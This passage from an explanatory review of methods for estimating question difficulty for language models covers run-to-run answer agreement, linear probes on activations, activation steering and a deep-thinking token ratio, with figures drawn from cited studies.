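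Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the bonus would affect training. But the evaluator would have to train a copy of the model to measure the effect, and the training could change which problems are hard for the model.

### Agreement between answers

When a model's most common answer is right, the share of runs that give it is the success rate. But a model can also repeat a wrong answer, which makes a hard item look easy, as on problem D. Agreement between runs is therefore more useful the more often the most common answer is right.

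*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 48 attempts per question. With gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, the most common answer was right for 92.7% of AIME 2025 problems but only 73.8% of GPQA Diamond questions. The most common answer was therefore wrong for about one in four GPQA questions, and agreement between runs would be misleading on those where most runs gave that same wrong answer. Wrong answers are also more likely to coincide when a question has only four options, as on GPQA Diamond.

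### Difficulty in a model's activations

An evaluator can also estimate difficulty before the model writes anything. A linear probe predicts difficulty from a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted to questions of known difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained such probes on 60 models. For the best model in each domain, predicted and actual difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.88 on competition mathematics and 0.81 on programming contests, where the difficulty scores came from human results. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also fits a linear probe to activations from before the reasoning begins.

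On grade-school mathematics, where the scores came from other language models' results, the best correlation was only 0.58. Part of that gap could come from using different questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoided this by predicting both kinds of difficulty for the same competition problems. The table gives their rank correlations for GPT-OSS-20B, along with those of a simple method that uses only the words in each question.

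| Effort setting | Human difficulty, activations | Human difficulty, words only | Model's success rate, activations | Model's success rate, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Activations predicted difficulty for students much better than difficulty for the model itself. A question's words alone also predicted difficulty for students quite well, so a probe may rely partly on topic or phrasing and could fail on a new kind of problem. The probe's predictions of the model's own success became weaker as reasoning effort increased. Some of this decline may come from the measurement, because each success rate was based on only five runs of GPT-OSS-20B, and more rates tie as the model solves more problems on every run.

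Training can also change what a probe detects. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning, probes for human difficulty stayed accurate or improved, while probes for model-derived difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that evaluators should recheck a probe for each new version of a model.

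The same study offers some evidence that a model's internal estimate of difficulty affects how much it writes. Pushing the small model's activations in the "easy" direction made its answers shorter and more accurate, while pushing them towards "hard" made its answers longer. Some of the extra length was repetition rather than reasoning. In one example, the unmodified model repeated a single word until it reached its limit, while the version pushed towards "easy" solved the problem.

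### Computation per token

Chen and colleagues try to measure how much computation goes into each token instead of counting tokens. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and an observer can convert the output of any layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. A "deep-thinking token" is one whose provisional prediction doesn't come close to the final one until about the last 15% of layers. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a chain.

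This ratio had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with −0.59 for length, across eight combinations of model and effort setting, each tested on four benchmarks. The ratio's correlation was negative in only two of the 32 cases, although one of those was −0.66. Each correlation came from only five groups of chains, so the individual figures are imprecise.

These results concern whether an answer is right, not how hard the question is. A higher ratio accompanies more right answers, so if the pattern held between questions, a higher ratio might indicate an easier question. The ratio also may not measure the total effort in a chain. When Chen and colleagues used it to select half of the attempts before taking a vote, computing it from the first 50 tokens worked as well as using the whole chain, with 94.7% accuracy against 94.0% on AIME 2025.

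Probes and the deep-thinking ratio both require access to a model's internal activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. Measures taken while a model writes can also depend on the chain's length, as Gjølbye and colleagues found for the path that activations follow. Before using the deep-thinking ratio to measure difficulty, researchers would have to compare it with success rates or difficulty for humans across items, while holding chain length fixed.
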